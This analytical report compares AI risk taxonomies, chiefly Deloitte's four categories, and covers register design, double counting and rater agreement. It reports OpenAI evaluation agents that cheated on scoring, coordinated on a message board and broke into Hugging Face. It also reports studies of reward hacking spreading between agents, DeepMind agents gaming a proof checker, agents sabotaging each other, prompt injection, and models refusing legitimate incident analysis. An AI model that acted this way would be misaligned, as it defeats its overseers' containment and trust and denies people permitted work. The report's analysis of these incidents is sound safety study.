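- Risk domain groups risks by what can go wrong, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. It suits auditors, who need to know what to test.
- Lifecycle stage groups them by where in development or use they appear, which suits developers.
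- Source groups them by where they originate. The Chinese standards committee TC260 separates risks within the technology from those in its application and from "derivative" risks.
- Ethical principle starts from commitments such as fairness and accountability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses it, and it helps governments agree on policy.

One paper concludes that no single taxonomy serves all uses, and its own taxonomy shows why. It splits a risk in two if the risk needs two methods of testing, merges two risks that auditors would always test together, and separates attacks from unintended failures. This is sensible for an audit, but it wouldn't help a purchasing department, which needs to know which risks it can raise with a supplier.

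The four principles don't cover every scheme. NIST organises its three focus areas by task, and Arthur D. Little divides risks by whether the AI fails or works too well. Deloitte's 2025 categories mix risk domains with risk sources.

Eticas has an interest in the argument, since it publishes a taxonomy and sells audits that use it. Departments that use separate taxonomies can't easily merge their risk registers. But a company can use one set of categories to assign owners, and add other labels to the same entries for auditors, developers or regulators.

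### A crosswalk from the four categories

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. Their entry for leaks of personal data has an exact match in four frameworks, a close one in two, and a narrow one in the EU AI Act, whose cybersecurity rules mention attacks on confidentiality. Their entry for discrimination has ten matches, none of them exact. Some of the other frameworks list a procedure, such as an impact assessment, rather than a harm.

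Whole categories are harder to match than single risks, so the table below uses only three grades. "Close" means that two categories cover nearly the same risks, "partial" means that they share some, and "none" means that they share few or none. The grades are judgements, and some of the partial matches are debatable.

| Deloitte, 2025 | McKinsey | MIT CISR | Deloitte, 2026 | NIST Cyber AI Profile | Cisco |
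|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Partial: privacy and intellectual property | Partial: mostly enacted | Partial: mostly data | Partial: Secure | Partial: data privacy violations |
| Capability | Partial: inaccurate output | Partial: embedded and enacted | Partial: data, models and applications | Partial: Secure | Partial: goal hijacking, poisoning and inaccurate content |
| Adversarial | Close: inbound security threats and malicious use | None | None | Close: Thwart | Partial: system misuse |
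| Market | Partial: third-party risk | Partial: changes by suppliers | None | None | None |

Only two of the 20 matches are close, and both are for adversarial risk. McKinsey, NIST and Deloitte all define this group by an attacker outside the company who uses AI, so the insurer could copy its entries on phishing and cloned voices from Deloitte's scheme into McKinsey's or NIST's almost unchanged. Cisco's match is only partial because its "system misuse" objective covers the use of an AI system to produce scams, which is a problem for whoever runs the system, while Deloitte's category concerns the scams' victims.

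Market risk is the worst match, because three of the five frameworks deal with the security or safety of technology and have no category for economic conditions. Similar names can hide such mismatches. Cisco's "supply chain compromise" means tampering with models and software, whereas Deloitte's market category includes dependence on one vendor and strain on computing power. Similarly, "evasion" in Cisco's list of objectives seems to mean attacks that adapt to a particular model or environment, while Deloitte uses it to mean altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Anyone who builds a crosswalk should therefore compare definitions, and ideally a few real incidents, before trusting the names.

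Converting labels between schemes that only partly match also loses information. In Deloitte's 2025 scheme, a leak through broad file permissions is an enterprise risk and a successful prompt injection is a capability risk, but NIST's scheme puts both under Secure. If the insurer records only the NIST label, it can't later tell which Deloitte category an incident belongs to. It should keep a short description of each incident in the register so that staff can reclassify it when a regulator or new supplier uses a different scheme.

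## Where the categories overlap

Even a company that uses only Deloitte's scheme can find that several labels fit one incident. The overlap comes from how Deloitte defines the four categories, so describing the individual risks more clearly wouldn't remove it.

### Risks "to" and risks "from"

Deloitte names two of its four categories for what suffers the harm (risks *to*) and two for where the threat starts (risks *from*), so the same risk can fall into one of each.

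| | From adversaries who use AI | From the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| **To the enterprise** | A caller with a cloned voice persuades a clerk to send out a customer's file | A supplier goes bankrupt, and an unknown buyer gets the company's stored documents |
| **To the AI's capabilities** | A criminal uses a language model to write prompt injections | A supplier replaces a model, and the new one makes more mistakes |

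Each of these examples belongs to two categories, which makes it hard to classify, like a blue wool coat in a shop that sorts its coats into wool, cotton, blue and grey.

Some risks stay in one category. When an insurer's chatbot invents a policy clause without outside manipulation, the error is only a capability risk.

The shorter names that Deloitte's Danish firm uses make the problem harder to notice, because the prepositions have gone.

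### Double placements in Deloitte's article

Buying a model from another company comes up in three of the four categories. Under enterprise risk, Deloitte warns that outside models may bring unknown vulnerabilities into a company's software. Under data poisoning, a capability risk, it warns that external models trained on public data introduce "a host of unknowns". Its market category includes third-party risk and dependence on one vendor. If an insurer gave each category to a different manager, three of them would have some reason to vet a new supplier.

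Data loss also falls under more than one category. Data security belongs to the first enterprise heading, but Deloitte begins its discussion of adversarial risk with a survey in which 28% of organisations were concerned about threats related to data loss. Deloitte also lists impersonation as an adversarial risk but recommends deepfake detection tools as a control for capability risks. Two teams might both buy such a tool, or each might leave it to the other.

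Headings within a category can overlap too. Deloitte's description of prompt injection includes reaching a model "via a backdoor with a hidden trigger". An attacker can put the trigger in a prompt, but somebody must have planted the backdoor first. Prompt injection and backdoors are both capability risks, so the same manager probably handles them, but the controls differ. Limiting an assistant's tools reduces the damage from either, while checking where a model came from helps only against backdoors.

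Deloitte introduces the four categories as "distinct" but concludes that the risks "cut across" them and that companies will have to combine several solutions. The overlap is reasonable in a planning guide because real incidents cross departments, and overlapping categories help people find risks they would otherwise miss. If the fraud team forgets about deepfakes, the team that runs the AI systems may still raise them. NIST's three focus areas for cybersecurity overlap on purpose for much the same reason.

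Overlap is harder to defend when a company uses the categories to add up its losses or to give every risk exactly one owner, because both uses require each risk to be in only one category.

### Where other schemes put prompt injection

Deloitte classes prompt injection, like hallucination, as a capability risk. Huwyler's nine-domain taxonomy puts it under "misuse", together with deepfakes and shadow AI. Deloitte splits those three risks among the capability, adversarial and enterprise categories.

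The auditing company Eticas lists "injected instructions" under "security and misuse", together with corrupted training data and other attacks on AI. IBM's AI Risk Atlas places prompt injection at the inference stage.

All four placements are defensible, but they could lead a company to different decisions. Huwyler describes the business impact of misuse as primarily reputational and legal. A company that took this literally might make its lawyers and press office responsible for prompt injection, although an attack like EchoLeak threatens confidential data first. Responsibility would more naturally go to security staff under the Eticas scheme.

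Adding categories doesn't eliminate overlap. Huwyler's taxonomy has 53 detailed threats, but it still lists backdoors under both misuse and poisoning, tainted models under both poisoning and supply chain, and model theft under both adversarial attacks and intellectual property. Huwyler classified all 133 incidents in a sample from 2025, but that doesn't show that each incident could fit only one category.

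The first version of Cisco's framework separated prompt injection from jailbreaking, but Cisco now puts both under "goal hijacking" and records differences such as the source of the input at a lower level. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, Cisco's post about the second version, explains that five researchers would probably disagree about how to classify the hardest attacks. Cisco has also written rules for borderline cases, with examples on both sides of each boundary.

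Merging makes sense for two categories that share most of their attacks and techniques. It would work poorly for Deloitte's scheme, because most enterprise risks involve no adversary and merging would lose a useful distinction. Cisco's new version still allows two labels for one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cisco classifies this as "reward hacking", because the agents were trying to influence their score, and as "excessive agency", because they went beyond the limits of the evaluation.

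### One incident in four categories

An outsider could use a language model to write the insurer a convincing email with instructions hidden in the text. If the insurer's AI assistant follows those instructions, it could send customer records to the outsider, and a regulator could then fine the insurer for failing to protect the records. Four departments could each have a good reason to put this risk in the register.

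| Category | Why the incident fits | Who might record it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | The outsider used AI to write the email | Fraud team |
| Capability | Prompt injection subverted the assistant | AI systems team |
| Enterprise | Customer records left the company | Data protection officer |
| Market | A regulator imposed a fine | Compliance department |

Placing the fine in the market category is the most debatable choice. Deloitte's heading is about regulatory uncertainty, and the fine might come from a law that has been in force for years. But Deloitte supports that heading with a survey about the difficulty of complying with regulations, so a compliance manager could easily read it as covering fines.

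Suppose all four departments estimate a 2% chance of the incident in the coming year and a total cost of $5 million. Each entry then has an expected loss of 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000, and the four entries add up to $400,000 in the register. The insurer's real expected loss is $100,000, because all four entries describe the same incident.

The extra $300,000 can lead to bad decisions. A control that would prevent the incident for $250,000 a year looks like good value against $400,000, but it would save only $100,000 a year. The incident would also rank above a risk with a 3% chance of a $5 million loss that only one department had recorded, although that risk has a larger expected loss, $150,000.

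Double counting also distorts estimates of how often bad years occur. Huwyler recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates thousands of simulated years and adds up the losses in each. If the software treats the four entries as independent, at least one of them occurs in 1 − 0.98^4 = 7.8% of those years. The insurer would expect a $5 million loss about once every 13 years instead of once every 50. Some simulated years would include two or more of these losses, recording $10 million or more for a single $5 million incident.

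The insurer can't reliably correct the total by dividing it by four, because the entries may overlap only in part. The fraud team's 2% could include AI-written emails that deceive employees rather than the assistant, and the data protection officer's 2% could include leaks that no attacker caused. If each kind of loss would still cost $5 million, the true total is between $100,000 (complete overlap) and $400,000 (no overlap). To narrow that range, the insurer has to find out what each department included in its 2%.

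### Recording the incident once

NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), a guide to merging risk registers, deals with similar duplicates. (ERM, or enterprise risk management, covers all of an organisation's risks.) In the guide's example, three entries describe outsiders stealing merger plans, marketing plans and legal documents. The risk manager replaces them with one entry that lists the threat, the asset, the impact and an identifier for tracing it back to the original registers. NIST adds that the entry should still specify the type of information, since the likelihood and cost of losing patient records may differ from those of losing internal documents.

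NIST also advises managers to look for items listed as risks that are really threats, vulnerabilities or methods. By that test, "AI-written phishing" and "prompt injection" are methods, and "regulatory fine" is a consequence. If the insurer's departments had used those names, three of the four entries would each have described only part of a risk.

NIST suggests sorting the merged register by category first, assuming that everyone has used the categories consistently. That would work badly here, because sorting by Deloitte's categories would put the insurer's four copies in separate groups, where nobody comparing neighbouring entries would notice them. Sorting by asset would work better, because all four departments would probably mention customer records.

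The insurer can avoid the problem by giving the incident one entry with separate fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | An outsider who uses AI |
| Mechanism | Prompt injection through an email |
| Asset | Customer records |
| Consequence | A fine, the cost of informing customers and lost business |
| Likelihood and cost | 2% a year, $5 million |
| Owner | The manager responsible for the assistant |

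These fields also explain why the incident fits all four of Deloitte's categories. The source makes it adversarial, the mechanism makes it a capability risk, the asset makes it an enterprise risk, and the fine connects it to the market category. The insurer can print a list for each category, and the incident will appear on all four with its $100,000. But the insurer must count each incident once when it calculates the company's total, and warn readers that the category totals add up to more.

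Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly write each audit finding once and produce the public summary, the client's report and the regulator's version from that record.

A single entry also needs one owner. NIST says the owner should have both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. At the insurer, the manager responsible for the assistant can limit which records it opens and where it sends them. The fraud team and the compliance department can still have their own tasks, such as warning staff or preparing to notify the regulator.

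A single entry is also easier to keep up to date. If new limits on the assistant cut the chance of the incident from 2% to 0.5%, the manager updates one entry and the expected loss falls to $25,000. With four entries, a manager who updated only one would leave a total expected loss of $325,000 in the register.

Departments may also respond differently to the same risk. For example, two may reduce it while a third accepts it. NIST allows either a separate row for each response or one row that lists both. The single row is safer if anyone will add up the losses.

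### How banks in the EU do it

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) requires large EU banks to record past losses in a comparable way. It came into force on 23 September 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). A bank puts each loss into one of seven event types, such as external fraud, then into one narrower category, and adds every attribute that applies. The Commission designed the event types and categories to be mutually exclusive, but lets the attributes overlap.

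If a bank suffered the insurer's incident, it would probably classify it as external fraud and then as "data theft and manipulation", which covers client data and cyberattacks. It would add the attribute for cyber-related losses, and another for third-party risk if an outside technology supplier was involved.

Even this choice is debatable, because another category covers the improper disclosure of confidential information, and the bank's own assistant disclosed the records. The Commission tells banks to pick the most relevant category in such cases. Two banks might still choose different categories, but each would count its loss only once.

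The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafted a taxonomy of operational risk events in which an attribute can describe a cause or characteristic independently of the event type (ORX, *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy*, 2025). ORX, an association for operational risk in finance, keeps separate taxonomies for events, causes and impacts. According to WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*, experts expect the EBA's attributes to help banks track risks that cut across event types, including those from AI.

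### When loose categories are good enough

Using separate fields takes more work. *EBA simplification package new OpRisk reporting rules*, from the accounting and consulting firm BDO, lists 26 narrower categories and 15 attributes in the EU scheme and notes that banks have to convert their internal databases. Someone recording a loss therefore picks one of 26 categories and considers 15 attributes, whereas Deloitte's scheme offers a choice of four. The European Commission allowed for this extra work by asking banks to add the new details to older losses only on a best-effort or voluntary basis, though they must still report losses going back to 2016 under the seven event types, which haven't changed.

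Adding fields also leaves fewer incidents in each combination of options. Four fields with five options each give 625 possible combinations, so if a company has recorded 40 incidents, at least 585 combinations will be empty. The company can usefully count incidents by source or by asset, but it will rarely have enough to compare full combinations.

Loose categories are good enough for a workshop to brainstorm risks, or for a board agenda that gives each category half an hour. They also suit a small firm where one manager knows every entry in the register and would recognise a duplicate. Nobody in these cases adds up money across categories, so an overlap causes at most a few minutes of repeated discussion.

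A company needs more structure once several departments enter risks and somebody uses the total to set a budget, but that structure can be simpler than the banks' system. The insurer could keep Deloitte's four categories as labels, allow each risk as many labels as fit, and require one row, one estimate and one owner per risk. That would stop the double counting, though staff would still have to read the descriptions to find every risk that involves, say, customer records.

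## What the categories leave out

A risk that fits none of the four categories may never enter a company's risk register. One way to find such gaps is to check the categories against a much longer list of AI risks.

### How much most frameworks cover

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes MIT's database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 frameworks. The database sorts them by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, unfair discrimination and environmental harm.

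Most frameworks mention only a few of these. The March 2025 update of an earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found that 65 frameworks covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered one and the broadest 19. (That is 79%. The 2024 paper's figure of 70% seems to be left over from its first edition, which had 23 subdomains.) The average had hardly changed since that edition, when MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, put it at 34% of 23, or about eight.

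In the 2025 figures, 63% of frameworks mentioned unfair discrimination and 59% mentioned loss of privacy, but only 5% mentioned multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents interact and may collude or set off each other's failures. In the 2026 paper, 7% mentioned multi-agent risks, or about five of 74 frameworks. Only 3% discuss the welfare of AI systems.

A low count isn't necessarily a fault, since a checklist for security staff doesn't need to cover wages. The Repository also has gaps, because it adapted an existing taxonomy to fit the risks it had collected and so can't reveal a risk that all 74 frameworks miss.

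### The four categories against the 24 subdomains

The table compares the 24 subdomains with Deloitte's category definitions and fourteen headings. "Only as a cost" means Deloitte raises a related subject, but as an expense, shortage or uncertainty for the company. The grades are judgements, and a stricter reader might move a few entries to the right.

| Domain | Covered | Partly covered | Only as a cost | Absent |
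|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | – | – | – | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; worse performance for some groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | – | – | – |
| Misinformation | False information | – | – | Loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious use | Fraud and scams | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | – | Mass disinformation and surveillance |
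| Human-computer interaction | – | Overreliance | – | Loss of human autonomy |
| Society and environment | – | – | Concentration of power; devaluation of human work; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm | Inequality and worse jobs |
| AI safety and failures | Unreliable performance | Lack of transparency | – | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

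Deloitte's scheme at least partly covers eight of the 24 subdomains, the same number as the average framework. But it omits unfair discrimination, the subdomain that other frameworks mention most often.

When a category covers part of a risk, readers can miss how much it leaves out. For example, the adversarial category includes malware but not biological weapons. The capability category includes bad decisions based on a false answer, but not a customer's emotional dependence on a chatbot.

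The "only as a cost" column shows how much the point of view matters. Deloitte lists strain on the electricity grid because data centres may run short of power, whereas Slattery and colleagues are concerned with emissions and resource use. The difference is greater for regulation. Deloitte warns companies that the rules may change, while the Repository's "governance failure" means rules too weak to manage AI. When the US government rescinded Executive Order 14110, developers no longer had to pay for the reports it required, but the risk of governance failure arguably rose.

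Four of the eleven absent subdomains concern AI safety. Deloitte comes closest to discussing an AI acting on its own when it remarks that AI's ability to improve itself might let it develop new phishing tactics, but the threat Deloitte describes there is from criminals.

### Agents that broke into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were less likely than usual to refuse such work and ran without the normal safeguards, because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

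METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and that agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed each other through a software service they all used, and one of them set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

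OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. They could already produce the right proof for any task, but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so the numbers are approximate.

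Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models. It believed the intruder was the "agentic attacker" that its industry had been predicting, but didn't know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own. It later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other services, and Fortune (2026) names Modal Labs as another company that reported access by an OpenAI agent.

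The incident doesn't fit well anywhere in Deloitte's scheme, and the best category depends on whose register it goes into.

| Category | OpenAI's register | Hugging Face's register |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Partial fit: the agents got into OpenAI's own research systems, but the main victim was another company | Partial fit: the intruder reached internal data, but the threat did not come from Hugging Face's own use of AI |
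| Capability | Best fit: the agents went beyond their task, though nobody had attacked them and they were highly competent | Poor fit: the flaws were in software that processes data, not in a model |
| Adversarial | Poor fit: no malicious person directed the agents | Best fit at first sight: the attack looked like a criminal's, but no person had ordered it |
| Market | Indirect fit: new rules or legal claims could follow | Partial fit: the cause was outside the company's control, but it was neither economic nor legal |

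Hugging Face had to close the flaws and replace the credentials whoever was responsible, so the label made little difference to its first response. The label matters more for estimating how often such attacks will happen. The number of criminal groups doesn't help predict accidents at AI developers, which depend on how many agents the developers test and how well they contain them.

Deloitte's advice on capability risks would have served OpenAI badly, because most of it is about stopping attacks on the model or catching errors in its output. OpenAI needed limits on what the agents could reach and someone watching what they did. The company has since said it is strengthening containment, monitoring and access controls.

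Hugging Face also ran into a problem that none of the fourteen headings describes. When it asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, because a log of real attack commands looks much like an attempt at hacking. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model won't refuse the requests.

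### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents also break rules in ordinary office work, and they can learn to do so from each other. This makes rule-breaking a concern for companies such as insurers, as well as for AI laboratories that test hacking agents with the safeguards off.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for problems in which one test was faulty and correct code failed it. They could report the fault, submit correct code that failed, or break their instructions by writing code that merely produced the answer the test expected.

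When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

A rejected cheat can still lead other agents to cheat, because it shows them a method. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

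Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain all of that gap, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and no one cheat.

The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't make one supplier's models a safe choice. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

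All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a planted fault, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat as well. A case at Google DeepMind suggests that the first cheat can also arise without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the checker accept unproved statements. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques.

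The same thing could happen at the insurer. Suppose its agents must attach a valid invoice before closing a claim, and the software that checks invoices wrongly rejects a common format. One agent discovers that the software accepts a blank page. If the shared log then shows the claim as closed, other agents may start attaching blank pages.

Vaid's experiments suggest that the insurer should remove the blank-page claims from the log, rather than mark them as rejected, and post a warning that names the faulty check. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and a second cut it to two. Warnings work best early. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

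A register with one row for each AI system can easily miss risks that arise when agents interact, because each agent may pass its own test. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. For instance, Anthropic put agents in a shared codebase and gave them conflicting instructions to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to malware. Two departments could unknowingly give their agents similarly conflicting instructions.

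Anderson is more cautious about the Hugging Face attack. The agents that found the message board were probably already trying to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group changed their behavior. Vaid's comparison of the same model alone and in a team is better evidence of a group's effect.

Deloitte's definition of capability risk includes malfunction, so a company can close part of this gap by adding two headings to that category, one for agents that act outside their instructions and one for problems that arise between agents. It would also need to test agents together, with the logs and shared files they will use at work.

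### Rules older than agents

A company looking to the law for a fuller list will find little about agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the publication dates of the frameworks in their crosswalk with the spread of agents in business, and found that every binding framework was finished before or during that spread. They conclude that only IBM's AI Risk Atlas and three frameworks written for agents cover them directly. The three are OWASP's list for agents, a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance and a standard called AIUC-1, all from 2025 or later.

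The coverage table by Galdon Clavell and colleagues also shows a close match for agents in AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks drawn from regulations and company policies. It shows no match in the MIT Repository, although the Repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which make up half of the table's agent category. The gap in binding rules seems real, but the list of exceptions depends on who does the matching.

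A rule can apply to agents without mentioning them. If an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover it like any other screening software. But the older rules lack detail on problems that only agents have, such as what happens when one agent hands a task to another. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore advise auditors to supplement the Act with one of the newer frameworks.

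### Harm to people outside the company

The other large gap, which adding headings for agents wouldn't fill, is harm to anyone but the company. Deloitte's categories cover losses to the company, so they include harm to others only when it also causes the company a loss.

Suppose the insurer uses a model to decide which claims to refuse, and each year the model wrongly refuses 200 claims worth $3,000 each, mostly from one ethnic group. The customers lose $600,000, which the insurer keeps. The insurer thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a penalty and legal costs totalling $2 million, so its register shows an expected loss of $100,000. A check that would prevent the wrongful refusals costs $250,000 a year. Based on the register, the check isn't worth buying, although it would save customers more than twice what it costs.

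Ordinary quality tests may not reveal discrimination. If a model makes errors for 1% of customers in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and for 11% of the rest, its overall error rate is only 2%. Someone has to decide to compare the groups. In the audit experience of Galdon Clavell and colleagues, systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before launch, not because bias is unsolvable. A list of risks with no heading for discrimination makes it more likely that this check will be left out.

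Other harms disappear in the same way:

- Users: a lonely customer who comes to depend on a company's chatbot is a regular customer in its accounts.
- Jobs: the insurer's AI-drafted letters save money partly by reducing wages. Deloitte has a heading for returns that fall short, but none for the clerks who lose their jobs when the returns are good.
- Environment: a data centre's emissions cost its customers nothing unless a government taxes them or the supplier passes on an expense.
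- Catastrophic misuse: if someone used a company's AI service to help make a weapon, the victims would probably have no connection with the company.

The case for leaving wider social effects out of a tool for companies is convincing for some risks. A chief information security officer answers for one organisation and can't do anything about national unemployment. A register full of risks that the organisation can't reduce would be harder to use, and governments are better placed to deal with the wider effects. The insurer, for example, has little influence over whether AI helps terrorists, since anyone its chatbot refused could try another service. The company that developed the model has far more influence, so the omission would be serious for a developer.

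The reply is weaker where the law requires a company to consider other people. The EU AI Act's data governance rules for high-risk systems address bias, and a person affected by certain decisions can ask the company that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires insurers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using AI to price life or health cover. These duties protect applicants and customers whether or not the insurer loses money.

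Deloitte's market category already includes regulation, so the insurer's duties could appear in the register as a compliance cost. But to comply, the insurer has to work out whom the system could treat unfairly, and an entry that gives only the size of the fine wouldn't lead anyone to compare error rates between groups.

Governments are probably not dealing with everything companies leave out, either. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, announced an analysis of more than 1,000 documents on AI governance, including laws and standards. The MIT AI Risk Repository team used a language model to rate the documents against the 24 subdomains. The five subdomains that the fewest documents covered were multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power, environmental harm and AI welfare. Most of the documents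 are American, and the collection is about AI, so general labour and environmental laws may fill some of these gaps. But the language model tended to find coverage that wasn't there, which makes the low counts more believable.

A company can keep the four categories and add a field to each entry in its risk register that lists the people outside the company who could be harmed. For the model that refuses claims, that field would list the claimants, and the owner of the risk would have to report the model's error rate for each group of claimants. The 200 refused claims would then be visible, but their $600,000 still wouldn't belong in the insurer's own expected losses. A board that looks only at total expected losses would miss them unless the register reports harm to outsiders separately.

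## Applying the categories: agreement, measurement and cost

New headings and fields improve a risk register only if the people who fill it in use them in the same way and the categories fit real incidents. A company also needs a way to test for each named risk and estimate its cost.

### Whether two people choose the same category

Suppose two of the insurer's risk managers separately sort 100 incidents into Deloitte's four categories and choose the same category for 70 of them. Some of those matches are due to chance. Say the first manager puts 60 incidents under enterprise, 20 under capability, 10 under adversarial and 10 under market, and the second puts 55, 25, 10 and 10. Random labels in the same proportions would match in 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 40% of cases.

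Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two managers, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, so they achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By convention, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial".

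Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot for rare labels. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They agreed on whether to apply the label "access management" to 92% of the records, mostly because neither of them used it for 243 of them. They agreed on only 34 of the 57 records that at least one of them gave the label, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.70.

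Nobody seems to have published an agreement study of Deloitte's four categories. Agreement scores for other schemes vary widely. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports one of the highest, 0.89, for engineers who sorted breakdowns of a service that runs AI models by four kinds of cause, such as infrastructure failures. Before the check, the engineers tried out draft rules on about a fifth of their 156 incidents, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. The check covered only 31 incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) reports 0.74 for incidents in the news, but a language model had labelled each incident first, and people correcting the same labels may agree more than people labelling from scratch.

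Broader judgements produce less agreement. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalises near misses less than wide ones, was 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of the harm. With ten incidents, one changed answer can move the result considerably. But MIT suggests the reviewers disagreed because they had different experience, the reports were incomplete and the categories called for judgement, all of which would apply at the insurer too.

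*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared large companies' public documents with the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains. Agreement between pairs of human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 (kappa). When they chose which risks it acknowledged, their labels overlapped by 48% to 64% on average. (If one person picks "privacy" and another picks "privacy" and "fraud", the overlap is one label out of two, or 50%.) Although the Repository's designers intended the subdomains to be mutually exclusive, careful definitions evidently left some doubt about which ones applied.

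People may find it easier to agree on what harm occurred than on why. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found acceptable agreement on types of harm but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed. Deloitte's scheme classifies risks by both cause and consequence. When a chatbot invents a legal citation and a court fines the company that used it, one manager may put the incident under capability because of its cause, while another may put it under market because of its consequence.

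The two people who tested the scheme in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) faced the same choice with invented citations, and both classified them by their consequence. They agreed on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1. That is a good result, but the sample is small. Two people who agree only 86% of the time would still agree on all 20 about once in 20 tries.

A company can write down such a rule rather than assume its staff share it. It could have two managers sort 50 past incidents separately, discuss the differences, add rules for the difficult cases and test the rules on new incidents. MIT did something similar with language models. After it added five clarifications to its instructions on EU AI Act risk levels, one model agreed with the reviewers' final answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the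 improvement may not carry over to others.

Separate fields, like those in the insurer's single register entry, may also help because each one covers a narrower question. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, described in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026), separately records the AI system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure.

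### Whether real incidents fit

Huwyler tested a nine-domain taxonomy on 133 incidents, dated 30 May to 17 November 2025, from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%), supply chain for seven (5%), and the other six domains for the remaining nine. Every incident fitted one of the domains, and Huwyler presents this "100%" coverage as evidence that the taxonomy works.

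Huwyler's categories cover all 133 incidents, but this is weak evidence for the scheme because Huwyler both wrote the categories and sorted the incidents, and reports no one else's classifications. The categories are also broad enough to fit almost any incident. A scheme with only two categories, "deliberate" and "not deliberate", would also cover all 133 but would be of little use.

The paper also describes the test in two different ways. An earlier passage dates the incidents from 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases, rather than misuse, as the most common failures. The percentages therefore deserve little weight. They also can't be used to size Deloitte's categories, because Huwyler's misuse domain overlaps three of them.

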